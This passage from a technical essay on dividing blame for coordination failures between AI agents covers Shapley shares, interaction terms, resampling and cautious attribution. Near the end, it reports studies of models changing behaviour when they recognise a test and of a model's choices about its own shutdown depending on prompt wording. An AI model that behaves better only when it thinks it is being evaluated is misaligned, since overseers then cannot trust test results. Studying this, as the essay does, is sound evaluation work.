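The term I is therefore the total loss of the two mixed pairs minus the total loss of the two unmixed pairs. For R and T, the mixed pairs lose 6 and 4, the original pair loses 14 and the reference pair loses 2, so I = 6 + 4 − 14 − 2 = −6. Each agent effect appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and only pair effects remain.

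For the small games in the next table, a single replaced agent plays its best response, and two replaced agents play the best joint choice. The last two columns give each agent's share under the two possible orders of replacement.

| Agents 1 and 2 | Δ1, Δ2, Δ | Interaction term | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare, Hare | 0, 0, 6 | +6 | 0 or 6 | 0 or 6 |
| Cooperate, Defect | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
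| Defect, Defect | 3, 3, 4 | −2 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 3 |
| Stag, Hare | 2, 8, 8 | −2 | 0 or 2 | 6 or 8 |
| Different rules | 5, 5, 5 | −5 | 0 or 5 | 0 or 5 |
| R and T | 8, 10, 12 | −6 | 2 or 8 | 4 or 10 |

A positive term means that the two replacements save more together than the sum of their separate savings. Someone who tests one agent at a time will then underestimate what replacing both could save, and for the hare hunters will conclude that nothing can be saved. A negative term means that the replacements remove some of the same loss, so the second saves less after the first. Replacing R saves 8 units while T is still in place, but only 2 after T has been replaced. In such cases it is sensible to make one replacement and measure again before deciding on the other. If the term is zero, the combined saving is the sum of the separate savings.

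The term combines four averages, so it is noisier than a removable shortfall. With 25 runs of each pair and a standard deviation of 3 between runs, its standard error is 1.2, compared with 0.85 for Δ1.

The Shapley value gives each agent its own removable shortfall plus half of I. Swapping the agents' labels leaves I unchanged, so a rule that treats the agents alike must split it equally. Each hare hunter would still be assigned 3 units even if one needed a single changed setting and the other needed months of retraining. The runs establish that the pair could remove 6 units of shortfall by changing together, but the claim that agent 1 caused 3 of those units also depends on the rule for splitting I.

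Some comparisons don't depend on how the evaluator weights the two orders. For example, a hare hunter with a stag-hunting partner has a share of at least 6, and the partner has at most 2. The ranking of R and T does depend on the weights, because T has the larger share when they are equal, but R does if the order that replaces R first gets more than two thirds of the weight.

### Two defensible rules

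The interaction term also depends on the reference policies. In the clash of conventions, suppose agent 1 follows rule A and agent 2 follows rule B. If the evaluator uses rule A as the reference for both agents, then Δ1 = 0, Δ2 = 5 and Δ = 5, so the interaction term is 0 and agent 2 appears to have caused the entire loss. If the reference is rule B, agent 1 appears to have caused it. The interaction term is −5 only if the evaluator leaves open which rule the pair should share.

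There is a good case for leaving the attribution open, because each agent cooperates fully and without waste when its partner shares its rule. Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for cases in which designers train agents independently on inconsistent welfare functions. They distinguish these from pure coordination problems, such as choosing a side of the road, where the parties only need to make the same choice and don't care which.

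In the clash of conventions, disagreement should be fairly easy to settle because the payoffs of 3,2 and 2,3 mirror each other. Every impartial welfare function (one that ignores which agent is which) recommends a coin toss that both agents can see. In the lopsided version, impartial welfare functions recommend different outcomes, each of which someone could defend in good faith. Maximising the total payoff gives 4,1, maximising the worse-off agent's payoff gives 2,2, and maximising the product of the payoffs gives a coin toss between the two, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

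But not every rule is defensible. Stastny and colleagues describe a game whose efficient outcomes are 15,10 and 1,11. The second has a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality, and no impartial welfare function would choose it. If a pair failed because agent 2 insisted on 1,11, it would be reasonable to hold agent 2 responsible. It is therefore worth checking that some impartial welfare function supports each side's rule before treating a loss as a clash between conventions.

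Their 2021 experiments tested how much agents lose from such disagreements. They gave agents based on tit-for-tat one of two welfare functions: total payoff, or total payoff with a penalty for inequality. In games where the two functions recommend different outcomes, agents from separate training runs lost a little when they shared a function and a lot when they did not.

Stastny and colleagues then built a flexible agent that accepts both functions. When its partner seems to be following the other function, the agent chooses again at random between the two. It punishes only what it still classes as defection. The scores below come from their coin-collecting game, where 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the functions.

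| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | Penalty for inequality | 0.12 |
| Flexible | Penalty for inequality | 0.91 |
| Total payoff | Flexible | 0.69 |
| Flexible | Flexible | 0.91 |

These four results amount to a substitution experiment. Measured by the score, Δ1 = 0.79, Δ2 = 0.57 and Δ = 0.79, so the interaction term is −0.57. The Shapley value assigns 0.505 to agent 1, which maximises total payoff, and 0.285 to agent 2. A flexible agent whose partner accepts only one welfare function ends up following that function, so Δ1 mostly measures how much the pair gains when agent 1 follows agent 2's welfare function. Agent 1's larger share therefore does not show that it is more at fault.

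The score also depends on which agent has which role. It rose from 0.12 to 0.92 when the two original agents swapped roles. The likely reason is that only the agent with a penalty for inequality tried to compensate itself when it had the disadvantaged role, and its partner punished it for doing so.

Flexibility also has a drawback, which Stastny and colleagues describe as a trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability. Suppose the clash is a repeated game in which each agent's rule gives that agent 3 units per round and its partner 2, and neither agent can gain by departing from a rule that its partner follows. If each agent keeps to its own rule, each can receive at most 2 units per round, which is what it would get by following its partner's rule. The mismatched pair therefore loses at least 1 of the 5 units available per round. An agent could reduce this loss by letting a stubborn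 partner receive more than 2, but that would give partners a reason to be stubborn.

The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs and chose from welfare functions that the researchers wrote. Later work with language models drops both conditions, though it studies cooperation failures in general without isolating normative disagreement. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), Claude 2 was very good at reaching agreement with copies of itself but ranked lower when it negotiated with other models. The strongest models in self-play also seemed to lose some performance by helping weaker partners follow the instructions. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that models with high scores on their own did much worse in simple teamwork, and that the order in which they interacted was critical. If two agents do better when one of them starts than when the other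 does, the difference is hard to attribute to either agent.

### Individual and collective capability

Some researchers score the pair separately instead of dividing everything between its members. In the delegation games of Sourbut and colleagues, an agent's individual capability is how close it comes to its best response to the partner it actually has:

individual capability = (own payoff − payoff of worst response) / (payoff of best response − payoff of worst response).

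Collective capability measures how far the pair's welfare rises above the worst equilibrium. If both agents respond perfectly, it is 0 at the worst equilibrium and 1 at the highest feasible welfare. If they respond less well, the zero point is the worst outcome that agents of their individual capability could settle on.

If one agent hunts hare, the other gets 2 from hunting hare and 0 from hunting stag, so when both hunt hare, each has an individual capability of 1. But the pair's collective capability is 0, because their welfare of 4 is the lowest of any equilibrium.

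| Agents 1 and 2 | Individual capabilities | Collective capability | Shapley shares of lost welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare, Hare | 1, 1 | 0 | 3, 3 |
| Defect, Defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 2, 2 |
| Cooperate, Defect | 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0, 1 |
| Stag, Hare | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 7 |
| Different rules | 0, 0 | 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

For the first two pairs, this description seems better than equal shares because it attributes the failure to the combination and shows that each agent did as well for itself as its partner allowed. It works less well for pairs further down the table. The exploited cooperator has an individual capability of 0 and its exploiter has 1, although the exploiter accounts for the whole loss. Two cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma would score 0 individually, since cooperating is the worst response to a cooperator, and 1 collectively. Individual capability measures how well an agent serves its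 own interest, so a low value does not indicate a share of the blame.

In the clash of conventions, both agents have an individual capability of 0, and the pair's collective capability is also 0. By this measure both agents are incompetent, because each could have earned 2 or 3 by adopting its partner's rule. That label is harsh, since they may have had no way to find out which rule the other followed.

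Sourbut and colleagues prove that individual competence guarantees very little about how well the pair does. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with more extreme payoffs than those used so far, such as 0.99 each for mutual cooperation, 0.01 each for mutual defection, 1 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Even if each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and always plays its best response, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which loses 98% of the distance between everyone getting their worst payoff and everyone getting their best. Other payoffs can bring this loss arbitrarily close to 100%. With the payoffs used so far, mutual defection loses 40% of that distance.

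More similar interests don't necessarily help. In the Traveller's Dilemma, each agent names an amount and does slightly better by naming a little less than the other. With 99 possible amounts, the agents' payoffs never differ by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agents still lose about 98% at the only equilibrium. Sourbut and colleagues also construct a game in which two agents can end up with almost nothing even when each reaches, say, 99% of what is available to it, although perfect responses would have given both their ideal payoff. The size of an agent's flaw therefore doesn't reliably predict the size of the loss.

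Capabilities are also hard to infer from records. Even with data on the agents acting alone and together, Sourbut and colleagues obtain only upper bounds. For collective capability, the bound is the lowest welfare observed divided by the highest. A pair that sometimes reaches 10 and sometimes only 4 has a collective capability of at most 0.4. Two agents that always hunt hare get 4 every time, so their bound is 4/4 = 1, although their true collective capability is 0.

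*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) makes the comparison experimentally for eleven language models. In a normal run, two copies of a model each hold part of the information and have to exchange messages. In a control run, one copy receives both partial descriptions and combines them alone. The drop from the control to the two-copy run measures the loss from coordination, which accounts for 80–86% of the total gap between working alone and working together. For every model, this loss was three to ten times as large as the part due to the extra reasoning needed to combine the descriptions. Both agents are the same model, so it would make little sense to attribute the coordination loss to one copy. The paper also found that features of a conversation's structure predict the gap. A formula fitted only to pairs of identical models explained 41% of the variation among mixed pairs, so at least some of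 the predictive features are common to both kinds of pair.

### Whether to divide the remainder

The view that a pair can be responsible for something that neither member is responsible for predates this research. Friedenberg and Halpern cite a 1968 argument by the philosopher David Cooper, who thought that blame for what a group does can be like the flavour of a good stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, and no ingredient has a fixed share of it. Naumov and Tao's *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2019) defines blame directly for coalitions, which are blamable for an outcome if they had a strategy to prevent it. The two stubborn hare hunters could have prevented the loss of the stag together but not individually, so the pair is blamable and its members are not.

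The practical reply is that someone has to decide which agent to change, and they can't tell which from an undivided loss of 6. The loss may also go unrepaired, because each hunter's owner can correctly point out that replacing only their agent would recover none of it, and neither owner has much reason to act if the 6 units belong to "the pair".

This is a serious problem, but equal shares are a weak solution to it. Assigning each hunter 3 units doesn't help anyone choose which one to change, because the repair requires changing both. Assigning each agent in the clash 2.5 units doesn't help either, because changing one of them is enough. Δ1, Δ2 and the interaction term give more information for choosing a repair than the shares do. The shortfall has to be divided when somebody must pay, for instance when two firms must compensate a customer whose order their agents mishandled. The evaluator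 then needs a rule, and half each is a reasonable default if nothing else distinguishes the agents.

Evidence other than the payoffs often breaks the tie. Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide a group's blameworthiness among its members. They require the individual scores to add up to the group's, and they acknowledge that Cooper would reject this. They also score every subgroup by what it could have brought about, including its influence on people outside it, and this can break a tie. For example, the hunters who could have arranged to hunt stag by exchanging messages had a joint blameworthiness of 0.75. If both had to take part in arranging it, each has 0.375. If only agent 1 could open a conversation, and agent 2 would have followed, agent 1 has the whole 0.75 and agent 2 has none. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from evidence about who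 could have started the coordination.

Such evidence is rarely so clear. In the main example, a committee of seven rejects a bill that everyone thinks should pass. The bill needs four yes votes, but five members vote no. One of the five believes that each of the other six has a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believes that any group of n members could raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would cost her a further 2,000.

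| What the member believed | Committee's blameworthiness | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her own vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure would raise chances by only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |

The votes are identical in all three rows. In the last row, the committee as a whole could have done less, but the member's share rises slightly because her vote would have mattered more. Friedenberg and Halpern do not settle whether to use the member's own beliefs and costs or those that society considers reasonable, and two agents' owners could easily disagree about which to use.

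Friedenberg and Halpern explain that where defendants are jointly and severally liable, the injured party can recover the full damages from any one of them. The customer with the mishandled order could then claim everything from one firm without first proving how much its agent contributed. That firm would have to seek a contribution from the other, and the two would still need a way to divide the loss.

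## Checking the scores before acting on them

Two firms dividing a customer's claim, or an owner deciding whether to retrain an agent, will want to know how far they can trust the shares. Shares of 5 for R and 7 for T could change with new runs, other references or a differently worded prompt. Some checks need only a computer and the existing data, while others need new partners or people.

### Sampling error in the shares

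An interval for the mean loss does not show how uncertain the shares are. Written in terms of average losses, with "ref" for a reference agent (here P or Q), the Shapley shares are

β(R) = ½[L(R, T) − L(ref, T) + L(R, ref) − L(ref, ref)],

β(T) = ½[L(R, T) + L(ref, T) − L(R, ref) − L(ref, ref)].

T's share minus R's is therefore L(ref, T) − L(R, ref) = 6 − 4 = 2. The 14 units that R and T lost together cancel out, so only runs with the reference agents, not more runs of R with T, will help decide which has the larger share.

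Evaluators usually get an interval by resampling. If each pair has 25 runs, the evaluator draws 25 of them at random with replacement, does the same for every other pair, and recomputes the shares. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If single runs have a standard deviation of 3, the intervals will be about 4.0 to 6.0 for R, 6.0 to 8.0 for T, and 0.8 to 3.2 for the difference. The intervals for R and T touch, but the interval for the difference excludes zero, because an error in L(R, T) or L(ref, ref) moves both shares in the same direction. The evaluator should therefore report the interval for the difference as well.

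The evaluator should resample whole runs rather than single rounds. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) resamples entire games between two agents because the ten rounds of a game are strongly correlated and the agents react to each other. The evaluator should also keep runs that share a scenario together when resampling. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, each group of six comparisons drew on the same literature. Resampling these groups instead of single comparisons widened the uncertainty intervals by 11 to 27%, though the models' ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

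All this treats P and Q as the only references that matter. If they are a sample from a larger population, the evaluator has to resample whole agents rather than pairs, because pairs that share an agent are not independent. Tieman and Markou (2026) did this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* for 38 models, which form 703 pairs. They drew 38 models with replacement, rebuilt every pair of different draws, recomputed their statistic, and repeated this 2,000 times. In the simulations of *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression* (2023), intervals from resampled agents contained the true value 90 to 94% of the time, against a target of 95%.

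The method fails with two references because half of all draws contain the same reference twice, and the table has no run of P or Q with its own copy. A rough substitute is to use the standard error of the difference between T's and R's agent effects, since T's share exceeds R's by exactly that difference. The standard error was about 2.45 when other partners could have taken part, which gives an interval of −2.8 to 6.8 for the difference. So T has the larger share relative to P and Q, but the data don't show this for the population that P and Q came from.

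An interval above zero can also mislead if the evaluator tried several replacements and kept the best. Suppose three candidates are no better than the original agent, and each average has a standard error of 0.6. The best of the three will still appear to save about 0.5 units on average. Choosing the replacement using one set of runs and measuring its effect using a separate set avoids this bias.

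### When the policies are estimates

An evaluator who can't rerun the agents has to estimate their policies from records. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that uncertainty in these estimates should never increase an agent's blame. They call a method Blackstone-consistent if it never assigns an agent more blame than the agent would receive if every agent's policy were fully known. The name comes from the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

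To satisfy this condition, the evaluator sets a range of plausible policies for each agent. The evaluator then searches all combinations of policies in those ranges, separately for each agent, and reports the lowest share that agent receives.

Suppose two hunters, agents 1 and 2, hunt stag with probabilities x and y and otherwise hunt hare. If both probabilities are above 0.2, the best replacement always hunts stag. Agent 1's Shapley share of the lost welfare is then (1 − x)(3 + 5y), and agent 2's is (1 − y)(3 + 5x). We know only from the records that each probability lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The true values are x = 0.7 and y = 0.5.

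| Method | Policies used (x, y) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True policies | 0.7, 0.5 | 1.65 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| Point estimate | 0.6, 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Plausible pair with the highest welfare | 0.7, 0.7 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 3.9 |
| Lowest share for each agent separately | 0.7, 0.5 for agent 1; 0.5, 0.7 for agent 2 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 3.3 |

The point estimate assigns 0.75 too much loss to agent 1, although its total is almost right. Using the plausible pair with the highest welfare ensures that the total never exceeds the true loss, but agent 1 still receives 0.3 too much. Only the last method ensures that neither agent receives too much, and it leaves 1.6 of the 4.9 units unassigned. The evaluator should report those units as unassigned, because scaling the shares up to 4.9 would give each agent 2.45, which is again too much for agent 1.

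Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the three methods on their grid task and on a version of the four-agent graph in which the team scores only when the agents divide equally between the two levels. They added random errors to the estimated policies and gradually increased the maximum error. Point estimates typically over-blamed an agent, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The cautious method never over-blamed anyone, but it assigned less total blame as the uncertainty grew. The highest-welfare method assigned more blame than the cautious one and sometimes over-blamed an individual.

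The choice of division rule also matters. Cautious versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when errors were fairly small. Average participation gave scores closest to those it would have produced with full information, while the Shapley value distributed more of the loss.

A large gap between an agent's point estimate and its cautious score suggests that the records are too sparse to support the blame. Even the cautious score can assign too much blame to an agent whose true policy lies outside the ranges. Since these agents all shared one reward, applying the method to the two hunters again assumes that total welfare is a fair standard for both.

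### Other references, partners and measures

More runs don't correct a poor choice of reference, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices. Suppose two other agents, U and V, could also serve as references. Each loses 5 with T and 7 with R, and they lose 1 with each other.

| References | Δ1, Δ2, Δ | R's share | T's share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 8, 10, 12 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
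| U and V | 9, 7, 13 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 1 |

In both rows, replacing either agent alone saves at least 7 units, replacing both saves at least 12, and the two individual savings overlap. But the agent with the larger share differs between the rows. In a mixed population, T has the larger share only if P and Q make up more than half of the references. Publishing this threshold is more useful than calling the ranking "sensitive", because readers can then judge which side of it their own case falls on.

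The evaluator should also try a second measure of the shortfall. When a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the hare hunter accounts for most of the loss under both lost welfare and the largest equal gain, but the stag hunter's small share falls to zero under the largest equal gain. The evaluator can't make this comparison for R and T because the table contains only summed losses, which is another reason to record both payoffs.

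*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) shows how much the partner mix can matter. Two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The researchers trained main-engine agents with four kinds of partner, including simulated players with human-like reaction delays and limits on perception, then tested every agent with unfamiliar partners of all four kinds.

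| Partners in training | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like limits | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Trained population | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Partners saved at several skill levels | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| One partner that learned alongside | 242.7 | 222.7 |

The first agent is last in one column and first in the other. Neither column ranks the agents fairly, because each agent met a different set of partners, and partners with human-like limits were the hardest for every agent. When Simmons and colleagues compared agents two at a time, using only kinds of partner that neither had trained with, the first agent was level with the second and third and ahead of the fourth.

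### Predicting the result of a new replacement

If T's share reflects something about T, replacing T should also help partners that weren't used in the estimate. The evaluator can write down the expected improvement, run T and a reference agent with new partners, and compare the actual improvement with the expected one.

The prediction needs care because T's share of 7 averages two different savings. Replacing T saves 10 when its partner is R and 4 when its partner is P or Q. The additive model predicts a saving of 7 with any partner, but its estimate of T's effect includes the loss with R. If the evaluator leaves that loss out, the prediction falls to 4. The corresponding predictions for replacing R are 5 and 2.

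- If replacing T saves about 7 on average, the loss with R was a fair sample of T's behaviour.
- If it saves about 4, the other 3 units in T's share came from the meeting with R, and retraining T would achieve less elsewhere than the share suggests.
- If replacing R saves more than replacing T, the ranking of the two agents does not carry over to the new partners.

One or two new partners are too few to separate these cases. If pair effects vary as much as those in the table, the saving would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 across partners. Using a dozen new partners would reduce the standard error of the average to about 1, which is enough to tell 7 from 4.

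A prediction can fail even when the shares are right. For example, replacing only one of two stubborn hare hunters recovers none of the loss, although each has a share of it. When the interaction term is large, anyone making a prediction has to specify whether the partner changes too.

### From software partners to people

Evaluators often use cross-play between software agents to estimate how well the agents will work with people. Simmons and colleagues write that researchers rarely test directly whether cross-play rankings predict this. They plan to do so with 100 participants, who will each play 20 rounds with each of the four kinds of agent and 40 rounds alone. The study will use ten separately trained copies of each kind, so that one unusually good copy can't decide the result. It has ethical approval but has not yet taken place.

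The closest existing evidence is discouraging. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi with two agents each and rate them as teammates. The correlation between these ratings and an agent's average score with unrelated software partners (its cross-play score) was 0.37. Excluding one agent that moved at random reduced the correlation to 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The two agents with the highest cross-play scores, about 16 out of 25, received low ratings. Agents trained to avoid private conventions scored 12.5 to 14.8 in cross-play and were among the highest rated.

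However, people's ratings of an agent correlated only weakly with the scores they achieved with it, at 0.20 without the random agent. An evaluator interested in lost welfare could therefore accept the findings about ratings and still hope that cross-play predicts scores with people.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) already test agents both in cross-play and with human partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The second paper compares only seven training methods, so the rank correlation between the two tests would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. Several such studies may therefore be necessary.

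The players in all these games share one score. People who negotiate for themselves have their own goals and can walk away, as they did from two of the selfish agents that Chawla and colleagues tested. So a ranking that holds in Hanabi or Overcooked may not hold in a negotiation.

### Wording and test recognition

With language models, the evaluator also has to vary the prompt. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) recalculated published results for three models in four social dilemmas and found that describing the game as sharing between friends rather than business raised the cooperation rate by 0.307 with the payoffs unchanged. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), the wording of a line suggesting a default choice mattered more than which model was playing.

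Some differences between models are more stable when a task is reworded. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) rewrote a contribution game as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about 94% of its tokens under both wordings. o1-mini remained much less cooperative, although the share of free riders among its agents fell from 69% to 46%. The comparison used older models and only one run of the new wording.

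Changing one word in a prompt can change a model's choices. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) had models choose tasks that earned credits for themselves and another instance. An instance that ran out of credits would shut down. When the prompt called the other instance its "continuation", GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to earn that instance 10,000 extra credits. It almost never did so when an otherwise identical description used the word "fork".

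The evaluator should run every pair under several prompt wordings that don't change the payoffs. If the larger share of the distance shifts from one agent to the other, the result applies only to the model with a particular prompt, not to the model in general.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Perrault and Wilder counted how often models mentioned that the situation might be a test or simulation. With the ordinary prompt, GLM 5.3 did so in 19% of responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, these rose to 46% and 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it in only 4 of 400 responses across all conditions. Many responses did not mention a test even when the prompt had disclosed it, so the absence of a mention is poor evidence that a model has not recognised one.

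GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 cooperated less when the prompt announced an evaluation. But that prompt also named average credits as the measure of success, so the models may have been responding to the goal rather than the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes somewhat better evidence, from Anthropic, that models act differently when they recognize a test. When researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress remarks about being tested, it became more likely in some cases to take harmful actions. Evaluators can compare test transcripts with records of ordinary use, and an agent that behaves much better in the test should not keep its low share of the pair's distance from the frontier.

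### Measuring properties instead

Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation proposes relying less on simulated dilemmas. Simple games are easy to score, but their results are hard to generalise. Complex games make it difficult to separate cooperativeness from reasoning ability. An agent that pursues its goals badly may also cooperate by accident, which would be falsely reassuring.

She suggests measuring the properties of agents that lead to good or bad joint outcomes, such as whether an agent looks for changes that benefit both sides, keeps commitments when it would gain by breaking them, predicts other agents' responses, and is easy to exploit. Researchers would need to find out how a property affects interactions and test how strongly a given agent has it. They can test one property with many different tasks, some of which may be harder for the agent to recognise as tests than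 another Prisoner's Dilemma.

For a shortfall like the one in the phone negotiation, this could be more useful than a share. If an owner knows that their seller agent rarely proposes extra terms such as a warranty, they know what to fix. But an agent may have a capability and not use it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), players risk losing their savings if their group contributes too little. When asked separately, several models ranked the available choices correctly and changed the ranking as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount in the game.

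Tilli acknowledges that the results may depend heavily on how researchers define the properties, and that an agent may show a property in one group but not another. She also accepts that simulations are still valuable for confirming that agents with certain properties produce the predicted outcomes. A later workshop version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only in relation to other agents. An evaluator would have to measure those with several partners, so the scores would again include pair effects.

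### A specimen report

A short report on R and T could look like the one below. The intervals are illustrative because they assume 25 runs of each pair and a standard deviation of 3 between runs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Lost welfare, the sum of both payoffs: R and T lose 14 units |
| Population | P, Q, R and T, every pair, without self-play |
| Reference | P or Q with equal chance in place of one agent; P and Q together in place of both |
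| Removable shortfall | R alone 8 (6.6 to 9.4); T alone 10 (8.6 to 11.4); both 12 (10.3 to 13.7) |
| Rule | Shapley value, with equal weight for both orders of replacement |
| Shares | R 5 (4.0 to 6.0); T 7 (6.0 to 8.0) |
| T's share minus R's | 2 (0.8 to 3.2) with P and Q as the only references; 2 (−2.8 to 6.8) if they are a sample |
| Remainder | 2 (0.8 to 3.2), which the reference pair loses as well |
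| Supported | Replacing either agent would reduce this pair's loss substantially |
| Not supported | T is the worse agent with partners in general |
| Still to test | New partners, other prompts, a second measure, human partners |
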